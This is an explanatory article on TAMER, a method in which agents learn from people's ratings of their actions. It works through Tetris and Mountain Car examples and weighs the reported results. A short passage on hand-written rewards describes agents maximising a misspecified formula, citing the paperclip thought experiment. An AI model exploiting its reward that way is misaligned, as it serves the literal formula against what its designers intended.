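# TAMER and Learning Rewards from Human Ratings, Compared with Learning from Comparisons

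## Background: agents that learn from human judgement

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a method in which a person teaches a computer program, called an agent, to do a task by watching it work and signalling approval or disapproval. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced it in 2008. The agent learns to predict the person's signals and then takes whichever action it expects the person to rate highest. Later researchers have mostly shown people two pieces of behaviour and asked which is better. Both approaches grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error under a numerical reward, and both use its vocabulary.

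### The basic terms, with a falling Tetris piece

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall one at a time onto a grid. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when the stack passes the top. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) used a grid ten columns wide and twenty rows high, with seven kinds of piece that appear at random.

The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to decide. In Tetris, it consists of the blocks already on the board and the piece now falling, and there are more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states. An *action* is a choice open to the agent in that state. A human player moves and rotates the piece as it falls, but the Tetris-learning programs that Knox and Stone knew of, including their own, choose a final resting place from a list of legal ones, so one action is one placement. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability that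 it takes action a in state s. The *task reward*, R, is the number that the task gives after each action, which in Tetris is the number of lines the placement cleared.

A placement that clears nothing can still be excellent, because it may set up the next five. Reinforcement learners therefore aim at the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give the standard formula:

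Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a line cleared by the present placement counts in full, and the reward for a line cleared ten placements later is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With γ = 0 the agent is myopic, meaning that it chooses using only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones.

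The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the agent does on average in the same state. For example, if the current board has a value of 12 under the agent's policy, a snug placement with an expected return of 15 has an advantage of +3, and a placement that buries an empty cell under other blocks, with an expected return of 7, has an advantage of −5.

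Delayed rewards make all this slow to learn. Suppose an agent starts from an empty board and clears four rows at once. Four rows hold forty blocks, so this takes ten pieces, and only the tenth earns a reward. Working out which past actions led to the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. A common solution, temporal-difference learning, moves the estimated value of each state towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. In its simplest form, this carries the effect of the four-row clear back only one placement at a time. The first success raises the value of the board just before the tenth piece, a later pass through that board raises the value of the one before it, and so on. But with 2²⁰⁰ states, the agent will hardly ever see the same board twice, so it also has to estimate how far what it learns about one board applies to similar boards.

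A deep reinforcement learning agent may need millions of training samples to learn a good policy for one video game, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019). That is tolerable in a simulator, but every trial on a physical robot wears out parts, and a car learning by trial and error could crash.

### Tasks without a usable reward

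Unlike Tetris, most tasks that people want done do not come with a score. Knox and Stone give the example of driving, where the agent should go fast while staying on the road and avoiding obstacles. To combine these goals into a single number, somebody would have to decide how much speed a near miss is worth. They add that when an agent serves a particular person, the right policy may depend on that person's tastes, which no general formula contains.

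A reward written by hand can also be wrong, because the agent maximises the formula as written, and it may leave out something the designer took for granted. Poole and Lee mention an extreme case, a thought experiment in which a machine turns the world into a paperclip factory because its only goal is to make paperclips. They say that real reinforcement learning algorithms often show milder versions of this failure, and they expect them to become more common as tasks get more complex.

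Researchers usually write a decision task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a discount factor γ, a distribution D of starting states, and a reward function R. An MDP without a reward function is called an *MDP\R*, a term Knox and Stone took from work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on learning from demonstrations. Nothing in an MDP\R makes one policy better than another, so that information has to come from a person.

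Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, define the problem of learning from a trainer's feedback. The agent receives a sequence of states and chances to act, and occasionally a positive or negative number from a trainer. These numbers correlate with the trainer's assessment of what the agent has just done. From this information, the agent must find the best policy according to a performance measure it never sees. In their experiments, this measure was the ordinary task reward. They asked trainers to aim for a high score, kept the score from the agent, and used it afterwards to grade the result.

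A person could help in other ways, such as demonstrating the task or giving advice of the form "when this happens, do that". Knox and Stone argue that giving plain approval and disapproval demands less of the trainer. Someone who could never fly a simulated helicopter may still see that it is flying badly, and a trainer may know that a move was good without being able to explain why. They also claim that judging a performance takes less mental effort than giving one. That sounds right, but they offer it as an intuition and did not measure it.

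### Ratings and comparisons

A *rating* is a judgement of one piece of behaviour on its own. It can be as coarse as a choice between two keys, for good and bad, or as fine as a scale with many classes. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and many papers call it a preference. When a Tetris piece lands in the left corner, for example, a person could rate that placement "good" or "bad", or compare it with a placement in the middle and pick the better one.

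However the person gives their judgement, they can judge a single action, such as one placement, a *segment*, or a whole episode. A segment is a short recorded stretch of behaviour, say five placements in a row, and an episode in Tetris is a complete game.

As Zhang and colleagues describe the two forms of feedback, trainers usually rate individual actions as they watch them live, but make comparisons between two clips of one or two seconds each. They pair comparisons with clips because, when a simulated robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one, it is easier to see which of two stretches of movement came out better than to say whether a particular twitch of one joint was good. A person can also rate a clip or compare two individual actions. A method that asks for comparisons of clips therefore differs from TAMER in both the form of feedback and the length of behaviour being judged,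 and either could cause a difference in results.

A rater who judges a whole game sees how everything turned out, but a single judgement on two hundred placements leaves the agent to work out which of them led to the result, which is the credit assignment problem again. Judging one placement at a time avoids this, provided the rater can foresee what the placement will lead to. Comparisons must also be converted into a numerical reward, typically with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the difference between two items' scores to the probability that a person picks one over the other.

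### Two meanings of "shaping"

Papers on this subject use the word "shaping" in two senses, which causes confusion. The older sense, which comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner and from animal training, is rewarding successive approximations of the desired behaviour. A trainer who wants a dog to ring a bell first rewards it for looking at the bell, then only for walking up to it, then only for touching it. Roboticists took up this sense early. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a computer model of the process that let a mobile robot learn several distinct tasks by gradually editing the same innate behaviours.

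In reinforcement learning, shaping usually means adding an extra signal to the task reward so that the agent learns faster. A Tetris programmer might subtract a little reward for every buried empty cell, so that the agent is penalized for a bad placement immediately rather than twenty pieces later. A careless bonus can change which policy is best, and potential-based shaping is a way of choosing bonuses that avoids this. Shaping can also mean that a trainer raises standards over time, but adding a signal to the reward doesn't require a trainer.

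Knox and Stone use "shaping" in the animal trainers' sense in their 2009 paper, including in its title. In a footnote, they explain both meanings and state that TAMER does not combine the human signal with the environment's reward. A year earlier, they had used "shaping" to mean adding rewards when they wrote that TAMER "does not rely on shaping". The method was the same on this point in both papers.

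### Agents that people trained before TAMER

The most literal borrowing from animal training was clicker training. A trainer first pairs the sound of a small clicking device with food, until the click itself works as a reward. Smith and Davis (2008) list three accounts of what the click then does. It may act as a secondary reinforcer (a stimulus that has become rewarding through its link with food), mark the exact behaviour that earned the treat, or bridge the gap until the treat arrives. The last two address a credit assignment problem, which is presumably part of the appeal for people who build learning machines. The evidence on animals was thin, however. Smith and Davis knew of only two earlier studies of the technique, neither of them on dogs. In their own study, the clicker did not shorten dogs' training on a simple task, but it did make the learned behaviour more persistent once the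 rewards stopped.

Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, applied the idea to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot pet. A European patent on a clicker-training method for robots, *autonomous robot* (2006), gives the example of teaching a robot to dig. The trainer breaks the behaviour into steps the robot can already do: sit, then the greeting gesture "hello", then dig. A secondary reinforcer guides the robot from one step to the next, and a primary reinforcer establishes the final behaviour once it appears. Kaplan and colleagues argued that the method was promising for teaching unusual behaviours and sequences of actions. Around the same time, Bruce Blumberg and colleagues trained a simulated dog in a similar way and taught it to associate sequences of actions with spoken cues. Knox and Stone object that neither group evaluated its dog with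 an explicit performance measure, so it is hard to tell how well the training worked or whether it would carry over to other tasks.

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world founded in 1990, and spent most of its time in a busy public room called the Living Room. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues had it choose one of nine actions every few minutes without being prompted, such as raising a topic of conversation, introducing two users, starting a word game called a roll call, or keeping quiet. Any user could type a "reward" or "punish" command, and the program also counted gestures such as hugging or spanking Cobot as weaker rewards or punishments. The program credited each signal to Cobot's latest action and passed it back to earlier ones, as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm does with any reward. It learned separately for each user and combined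 the results according to who was in the room.

Between May and October 2000 Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback 3,171 times, about once for every twenty actions, from 254 users. The average reward went down over time, which would usually mean the experiment had failed, but Isbell and colleagues argue that average reward was the wrong measure. They say that people got bored with things that had amused them at first, and that users who had got Cobot to behave as they liked saw no need to keep rewarding it. Their best evidence is a user they call User M, who gave feedback 594 times. Two of the nine actions were roll calls, so random choice would have produced one with a probability of about 0.22. For User M, Cobot learned to choose them with probability 0.99, which matched what that user had been rewarding. Yet User M gave feedback less and less often over time.

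The evidence from Cobot is persuasive but narrow. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback twenty times or fewer, and for most people Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random choice. The study does establish a problem with treating human signals as ordinary reward. Trainers stop giving feedback when they are satisfied, and an algorithm that adds up rewards counts their silence as worth less than praise.

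In 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Laboratory found another difficulty when they let people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with a table of Q estimates for every state and action. At each step, its reward was the task's own reward plus any reward from the person, which is shaping in the reinforcement learning sense. Q-learning treats every reward as feedback on a past action, but trainers also used rewards to encourage what they hoped the robot would do next. The algorithm then credits a reward that means "yes, pick up that bowl" to the step that brought the robot near the bowl. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) also reports this use of rewards, and that trainers gave more positive feedback than negative. In response, Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot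 to accept guidance about future actions as well.

Knox and Stone put Cobot and the kitchen robot in the same class. Both systems used the human signal as the reward for a standard algorithm, and neither explicitly modelled how the trainer gives that signal.

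## How TAMER turns ratings of actions into behaviour

TAMER, unlike Cobot and the kitchen robot, uses the trainer's signals to build a model of the trainer. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has a rule, the *human reinforcement function* H, that gives a number H(s, a) to each action a in each state s. For example, if each press of the "good" key counts as +1 and the trainer would press it twice for a certain placement on a certain Tetris board, then H is +2 for that placement on that board. The agent has no access to H, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ (read "H-hat"), from the signals the trainer sends. At each step, it takes the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state.

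The trainer alone therefore decides what counts as good behaviour. For example, a trainer could teach a Tetris agent to lose as fast as possible, mainly by giving high ratings to moves that build tall columns.

### The case for predicting the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone's argument starts from how people judge moves. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces now but will lead to trouble. A trainer who sees this will disapprove at once. The signal reflects the trainer's beliefs about the move's long-term effects, effects that a reinforcement learner would have to infer from rewards that arrive much later. In the ten-piece Tetris clear, a trainer who can see where the first piece is leading can approve of it as soon as it lands.

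The signal also comes soon after the action, delayed only by the time the trainer needs to decide and press a key. The agent therefore doesn't have to search a whole game for the rated action, which must be one of the last few. In a slow task like Tetris, the trainer has time to rate each placement separately.

If trainers look ahead and respond quickly, each signal labels a known piece of behaviour, such as +1 for a particular placement on a particular board. Learning H from such examples is *supervised learning*, fitting a function to examples whose answers are known, as a spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam. This is usually much easier than reinforcement learning because it avoids most of the credit assignment problem.

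The agent should therefore also be myopic, with a discount factor γ of 0. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues) likens a human signal to a "trivially delayed, noisy sample of expected return". Return is already a sum of future rewards, so an agent that added up future ratings would count some of those rewards twice. Suppose a trainer gives +2 to a placement because it prepares a four-row clear, and later gives +3 to the clear itself. An agent with γ close to 1 would value the first placement at nearly 5, although the trainer had already taken the clear into account in giving the +2.

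Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that the trainer of a myopic agent has to communicate the correct behaviour in each context, such as going left at a certain corner. An agent that planned ahead could learn from a signal that it had reached the goal and work out the turns itself.

The method also fails if the trainer doesn't look ahead. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) concludes that TAMER will learn a bad policy if the trainer's feedback reflects only the immediate reward. In Tetris, such a trainer would press the "good" key only when a row disappeared. The agent would learn to clear any row it could immediately, but not to keep the board tidy in the meantime.

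Much therefore depends on whether real trainers look ahead. Knox, Fasel and Stone conjecture that they do, but had not tested this experimentally, and cite TAMER's success at Tetris as support. That evidence is fairly indirect, since it suggests that the trainers' signals held enough information to learn a decent policy in one game, but not what the trainers had in mind. H may also not be stable enough to learn, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) objects that TAMER expects feedback that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy.

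### One pass through the 2009 algorithm

The agent describes each state and action with a list of numbers called features, and its model predicts a rating from them. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone set the state and feature lists to zero at the start and then run the following loop once per time step:

1. Read h, a single number for the trainer's feedback since the previous time step.
2. If h is 0, go straight to step 5.
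3. Compute the error, which is h minus the rating that the model predicts for the previous action.
4. Adjust the model to make this error smaller.
5. Read the new state.
6. Predict a rating for every available action and select the action with the highest prediction.
7. Store the features of the state and selected action, take the action, and wait for the next time step.

The general method leaves the choice of model open. Knox and Stone used a linear one, in which each feature fᵢ has a weight wᵢ:

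Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Step 4 then changes every weight by gradient descent, a standard way of reducing an error in small steps:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ

The step size α controls how far one signal moves the weights.

Take a cut-down Tetris model with two features, the number of cells that a placement buries and the number of rows that it adds to the tallest column. Suppose the current weights are −0.5 for buried cells and −0.2 for added height. The agent makes a placement that buries one cell and adds two rows, for which the model predicts a rating of (−0.5 × 1) + (−0.2 × 2) = −0.9. The trainer presses the "bad" key twice, so h = −2 and the error is −2 − (−0.9) = −1.1. With α = 0.1, the new weights are:

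- buried cells: −0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.1) × 1 = −0.61
- added height: −0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.1) × 2 = −0.42

The model would now predict −1.45 for the same placement, halfway between the old prediction and the trainer's rating. In practice Knox and Stone used a step size of 0.01 or less, which would have moved the prediction only to about −0.955.

The weight on height moved twice as far as the weight on buried cells because the height feature was twice as large. But the trainer may have minded only the buried cell. One rating isn't enough to tell which feature the trainer disliked, though later ratings can make this clear. Suppose the next placement also adds two rows but buries nothing, and the trainer presses the "good" key once. The model predicts −0.84, so the error is 1.84, and the weight on height rises from −0.42 to about −0.05. The weight on buried cells stays at −0.61 because that feature was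 0. Knox and Stone found that their agents did better when all the features had roughly similar ranges. They thought the likely reason was that TAMER learns from few samples and in small steps, which leaves little opportunity to correct the weights in this way.

The update in step 4 gives recent signals more influence than old ones. Knox and Stone wanted this because they suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, in which case old ratings go out of date.

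TAMER skips the update at h = 0 because a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped because the agent is good enough. Suppose Ĥ for a good kind of placement has reached +1.5 when the trainer leaves the room. If silence counted as a rating of 0, every further placement of this kind would produce a negative error, and the agent would gradually unlearn what it had been taught. Cobot's users stopped giving feedback in much this way. Skipping the update leaves the model unchanged, so the agent can carry on alone. The downside is that trainers can't use silence as feedback, for example by withholding praise as mild criticism.

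The original 2008 algorithm differs mainly in its timing. Knox and Stone had trainers rate each Tetris placement while the next piece was falling, after the agent had already chosen where to put that piece. The agent could therefore repeat a bad move once before the first negative rating had any effect.

This is all close enough to ordinary reinforcement learning that Knox and Stone published instructions for converting one into the other. They start from Sarsa(λ), a temporal-difference algorithm that learns Q values. Leaving aside its mechanism for passing credit to earlier actions, its error is

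r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the task reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Setting γ to 0 removes the middle term. Replacing r with h then leaves h − Q(s, a), which is TAMER's error with Q in the place of Ĥ. The other changes are to skip the update when h is 0, always take the action with the highest estimate, stop passing credit to earlier actions, and probably lower the step size. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, accordingly describe TAMER's model of human reward as an action-value function too. The two are the same thing when future reward counts for nothing.

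### What the Tetris agent has before training starts

The real Tetris agent uses more features than the two in the example. Knox and Stone describe a board by the heights of its ten columns, the height of the tallest column, the nine absolute differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block above them in the same column. They report 22 features but list 21. A later Tetris agent, in *How humans teach agents*, had 46.

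To choose a placement, the agent computes the board that would result from each legal placement, after any full rows are removed but before the next piece appears. It subtracts the present board's features from the new board's and uses the differences as inputs to Ĥ. A placement that adds one hole and leaves the maximum height unchanged has a 1 for holes and a 0 for maximum height, whatever the board looked like before.

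The subtraction doesn't affect which placement the agent chooses, because in a linear model it changes every candidate's score by the same amount, but it does affect learning. For example, the agent might make a neat placement that adds no holes to a board that already has twelve. The trainer presses the "good" key, and the rating is higher than the model predicted. If the inputs were the features of the resulting board, the update would raise the weight on holes in proportion to the twelve holes, pushing the model towards treating holes as desirable. With differences as inputs, the feature for holes is 0, so its weight doesn't change.

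Knox and colleagues report that the agent showed no appreciable learning when they modelled ratings as a function of the state alone, but that modelling them as a function of state and action worked well. Their explanation is that if the model scores states, the trainer's signals have to put all the states in the right order, which is very hard even in a fairly small task. If it scores actions, the signals only need to give the best action in each state the highest score.

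Before training starts, the programmers give the Tetris agent a list of legal placements, the exact effect of each placement on the board, and a short list of features that a good player looks at. The agent only has to learn from the trainer's signals how much each feature should count. An agent whose inputs were the 200 cells of the grid would also have to learn that covered gaps matter.

Knox and Stone took their Tetris board features from earlier research by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, and some of the autonomous learners they compare with TAMER also used linear combinations of these features. The features may well be one reason TAMER can learn Tetris quickly, but they don't by themselves explain why it would learn faster than those learners.

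Such a simple model can't learn everything a trainer might want to teach. Because Ĥ depends only on how the board changes, and does so linearly, adding a hole lowers the predicted rating by the same amount on a nearly empty board as on one where the stack is two rows from the top. A trainer who thinks the second case is much worse can't teach the model that difference. Other versions of TAMER, including Deep TAMER, use more flexible models. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Deep TAMER as an extension to tasks where the input is pixels.

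One-step lookahead also requires the agent to know what its actions will do. In Tetris this is easy because only the next piece is random. When an action's outcome is uncertain, Knox and Stone suggest averaging the features of the possible next states, weighted by probability. If the effects of actions are unknown, the agent could learn them. Knox and Stone expect small errors to do little harm because the agent looks only one step ahead.

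### Picking the best-rated action

With a small step size and a few games of feedback, Ĥ may never get near the trainer's actual numbers. Knox and Stone argue that it only has to put the actions in the right order. For any two actions a₁ and a₂ in the same state, they want

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) ⇔ H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

where ⇔ means that each side is true exactly when the other is. Suppose a trainer would rate three placements on some board at +3, +1 and −2, and the model predicts 0.20, 0.05 and −0.10. The predictions are all far too small, but the agent makes the same choice as it would if it knew H exactly. For an agent that always takes the top action, the condition is even stricter than necessary, since swapping the two lower placements would change nothing. The agent also never has to choose between actions in different states, so it does no harm if the predictions on one board are all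 too high by the same amount.

The size of a rating still affects learning. When the prediction is 0, a rating of −4 moves the weights four times as far as a rating of −1. Because the linear model uses the same weights on every board, a trainer who overreacts to one kind of mistake can change how the model ranks placements on boards where the trainer had no complaint.

The condition also assumes that the trainer has one definite policy in mind. Based on their observations, Knox and colleagues think that this is unusual and that trainers typically accept any of a set of policies as good enough. The set may grow when the trainer gets bored, or shrink when the agent does better than expected.

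A TAMER agent always takes the top-rated action, and it can usually learn without taking random ones because its trainer can push it to try something else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers often have the agent take a random action some of the time, because otherwise it might settle on the first thing that worked and never find anything better.

Suppose an agent has three actions in some state, and Ĥ is 0 for all of them. It picks one at random, say "left", and the trainer disapproves. Ĥ for "left" drops to −0.1 while the others stay at 0 (assuming they share no features with "left"), so on its next visit to this state the agent tries one of the others. If the trainer disapproves again, the agent tries the last one. If the trainer approves, Ĥ for that action rises above 0 and the agent keeps choosing it.

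Knox and Stone told their Tetris trainers that if the player wasn't taking an action they wanted, they could punish more and praise less until it did, and then reward that action heavily.

Greedy choice isn't enough when the trainer doesn't know about some actions or can't evaluate them. A trainer who approves of a passable action keeps it rated highest, so the agent keeps choosing it and the trainer may never see a better one. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car sits between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. A trainer new to the task might well punish the car for driving away from the goal.

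Knox and Stone tried to prevent this when AI students and postdocs trained Mountain Car agents for them. The trainers first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal strategy, and their instructions warned them not to accept an agent as "good enough" when it could be much better. That was sensible, but it is slightly at odds with the idea that a trainer only needs to be able to judge a performance, not give one. A person who can't do the task may have trouble noticing that a decent performance is far from the best one.

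An early punishment can also make the agent avoid an action permanently. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem when they used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Their model predicted the rating of an action by averaging past ratings of the same action in the most similar situations, so one or two harsh ratings at the start could make the robot avoid that action everywhere. They therefore shrank each past rating towards 0 as its situation became less like the current one. For example, at a distance of 0.5 on their scale, a rating of −1 counted as −0.75. When actions tied for the highest predicted rating, the 2008 Tetris agent chose between them at random, while Nexi repeated its previous action, because frequent changes made it harder for the trainer to time the feedback.

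Random or deliberately poor actions can also prompt a trainer to give more feedback. In one experiment in *How humans teach agents*, Knox and colleagues had an agent choose actions it rated lower whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. The trainers gave more feedback overall, but the effect on the agent's final performance was unclear.

### Crediting a signal when actions come quickly

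In Tetris, each piece takes more than a second to fall, which is long enough to rate the previous one. The Mountain Car agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so several actions may pass before the trainer presses the key. Knox and Stone judged, from experience and from studies of human reaction times, that a trainer can rate each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. They had not studied where the limit lies.

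In 2008, Knox and Stone suggested handling fast tasks by applying each signal to all previous actions, with exponentially less weight on older ones. This would give the most weight to the newest action, which the trainer hasn't had time to react to. The 2009 algorithm instead uses an explicit assumption about how long trainers take to respond.

It describes this delay by a probability density f(x), where x is the number of seconds between an action and the signal about it. Suppose a time step began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. The step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to what happened in it:

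cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The credits of all the steps add up to 1, which assumes that each signal refers to exactly one action. Knox and Stone accept that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, but expect the effect to be small because recent actions share the credit anyway.

For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, and that no other delay was possible. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second inside this window and 0 outside it. If the trainer presses a key just as a time step ends, the four latest steps get these credits:

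| Time step | Seconds before the signal | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 s | 0 |
| Second newest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third newest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth newest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The algorithm multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds up the results, and makes a single update using the sum. Suppose the car accelerated left in the two oldest steps and right in the two newest, and the trainer then pressed the "good" key. Suppose also that the model has only two features, one for "left" and one for "right", both with a weight of 0. The sum is 0.75 for "left" and 0.25 for "right", and the model predicts a rating of 0, so the error is 1. With α = 0.1, the weight on "left" rises by 0.075 and the weight on "right" by 0.025.

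The actual Mountain Car agent used features that depend on the car's position and speed, so it could learn to accelerate left in some situations and right in others. But the example shows how credit can go to the wrong action. If the trainer was pleased only with the acceleration to the left, "right" still got some of the praise. Repeated ratings tend to correct this as long as the actions around the one the trainer means vary. When one action nearly always follows another, the agent can't easily tell which of them the trainer was rating.

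Treating all delays in a window as equally likely is crude, so Knox and colleagues proposed a gamma distribution, a curve that rises quickly and then tails off. They based it on a 1984 study by William Hockley in which people searched a display and pressed a button to report their decision, a task somewhat like watching an agent and judging it. They also suggested fitting the curve to each trainer's measured reaction times, because people differ and some judgements take longer than others.

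For the Nexi robot, Knox and colleagues kept the uniform distribution but widened it to between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. They also made each recent action a separate training example, labelled with its share of the trainer's signals, so the model no longer had to learn from a blend of several actions. For example, if the trainer pressed a button 0.5 seconds into a new action, that action and the one before it would each get half the credit, because each accounts for half of the possible delays.

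The robot also added a delay, because it took a moment to change its movement after selecting a new action. During this time, the trainer could still be rating the old movement while the program was already assigning credit to the new action. Knox and colleagues therefore made each action last long enough for the trainer to see it, 2.5 seconds for a turn and 1.5 seconds for moving forward or staying still.

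None of these schemes can handle a signal about something that hasn't happened yet. Trainers of the kitchen robot had used rewards to encourage the next action, and Knox and colleagues expected trainers in general to do the same. In their example, a dog stares at a cupcake and its owner shouts "No!" to stop the dog from eating it. She doesn't mind the staring, but TAMER would apply the "No!" to it. They thought an agent should learn from feedback on both past and intended actions, but saw no obvious way to divide the credit between them. In the meantime, Knox and Stone told their Mountain Car trainers not to rate an action before it had occurred.

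## How fast TAMER learns, and on which tasks

The claim that TAMER learns quickly is about *sample complexity*, the number of trials an agent needs to learn a task. Knox and Stone argue that a TAMER agent reaches a "good" policy after very few trials. They don't argue that its final policy is better, and their own data suggest that well-tuned reinforcement learners reach a higher final level after many more trials.

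Learning in fewer trials may not take less time, because a TAMER agent has to play slowly enough for a person to follow, while a program that learns Tetris by itself can play as fast as the computer allows. The number of trials matters most when each one is expensive. Knox and Stone had physical robots and self-driving cars in mind, but they tested TAMER on two simulated tasks where trials cost almost nothing.

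### Tetris: 66 lines by the third game

Nine people, five well versed in AI and four with no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. Knox and Stone told them nothing about the agent's features or learning method beyond what they needed to use the keys. Each person did two practice runs and then a third that counted. An untrained agent places pieces at random, but by the third game of the counted run, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines.

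Performance improved little after that. Knox and Stone found that trainers gave more feedback in each game until the third, then much less, although the games lasted about as long as before. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better.

Knox and Stone compare this result with those of four programs written by other researchers. RRL-KBR and policy iteration both learn a value function. Policy iteration alternates between estimating how good its current policy is and improving it. The genetic algorithm and CE+RL search for good weights directly. They play many games with different sets of weights and build new sets from the ones that scored best.

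| Learner | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| CE+RL | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER reached a slightly higher score than RRL-KBR in one-fortieth as many games, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER.

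TAMER's ceiling was low even though some of the strongest programs also scored boards with a linear combination of features. Knox and Stone offer two possible reasons, both from informal analysis. One is that TAMER makes a small correction after every signal and never reduces its step size, so the weights may never settle on very good values. Their own Sarsa(λ) agent, which also learned in small steps, cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. The other is that a linear model may be able to describe an excellent policy but not predict ratings well. The trainers may also have limited performance if they were satisfied with decent placements.

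### Problems with the Tetris comparison

The zeros in the table are weak evidence of how well the other programs learn, because policy iteration and CE+RL play 100 games before they change anything, and the genetic algorithm plays 500. Any such program that started with random play would score about zero in its third game.

Knox and Stone's text and table seem to conflict on how policy iteration started. They write that it began with hand-coded weights that already cleared about 30 lines per game, and that it reached several thousand lines after about 50 games. Their table lists about 0 lines at game 3 and a peak at game 1,500. If the text is right, policy iteration cleared nearly half as many lines as TAMER before it had learned anything, and far more by game 50. The hand-coded weights gave it a head start, but TAMER's trainers also brought knowledge of the game.

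The table omits a faster autonomous learner, a version of RRL-KBR that cleared about 42 lines in its third game. Its developers rejected it because it had lost what it had learned by the fifth game and eventually played worse than a random agent. Knox and Stone acknowledge this version and call it the only program they found that came close to TAMER after three games. Given this result, TAMER's advantage looks more like greater stability than a fortyfold gain in speed.

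The evidence for TAMER's stability is weaker than the evidence for its speed. Knox and Stone say that TAMER was the only Tetris learner of its type that clearly didn't unlearn, but they base this on an agent that one of them trained for longer. Most of the nine trainers stopped too early to show that their agents wouldn't unlearn.

The scores for all four competing methods came from other papers, so differences in the game program, the features or the tuning could account for part of the gap. The comparison also leaves out the trainers' first two runs, which were practice. That makes sense if a person is going to train many agents, since they only have to learn the job once, but for someone who wants a single agent, the practice adds to the time needed.

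One outlier makes the later scores look better than they are. In the ninth game, a single agent cleared 809 lines, the highest score of the experiment. With nine trainers, that game alone added about 90 lines to the average, which is more than the agents' average of 65.89 in game 3. The outlier doesn't affect the game 3 figure.

### Mountain Car: an early lead that a tuned learner makes up

Mountain Car gives a cleaner test, because Knox and Stone ran Sarsa(λ) themselves and gave it the same kind of linear model as TAMER. Sarsa(λ) has a good record on this task. They tuned one version, Sarsa-3, to collect as much reward as possible over its first three episodes, and another, Sarsa-20, over its first twenty. For each version, they varied one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated this for fifty or more rounds. The car loses one point per time step until it reaches the top of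 the hill, so a higher score means a quicker climb.

Nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty episodes. The first agent was practice, and the results combine the other two. On average, the TAMER agents beat Sarsa-3 throughout. They beat Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes and performed about as well as it did after that. Because of the early lead, TAMER's total reward over the whole run was better than that of either Sarsa version.

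These results don't count Sarsa's fifty rounds of tuning or the twenty practice episodes each person had with TAMER. The tuning probably involved far more driving than one person's practice, and if so, TAMER's real advantage in trials was larger than the graphs show. But a tuned learner can run without anybody watching it, while each new TAMER agent needs a trainer.

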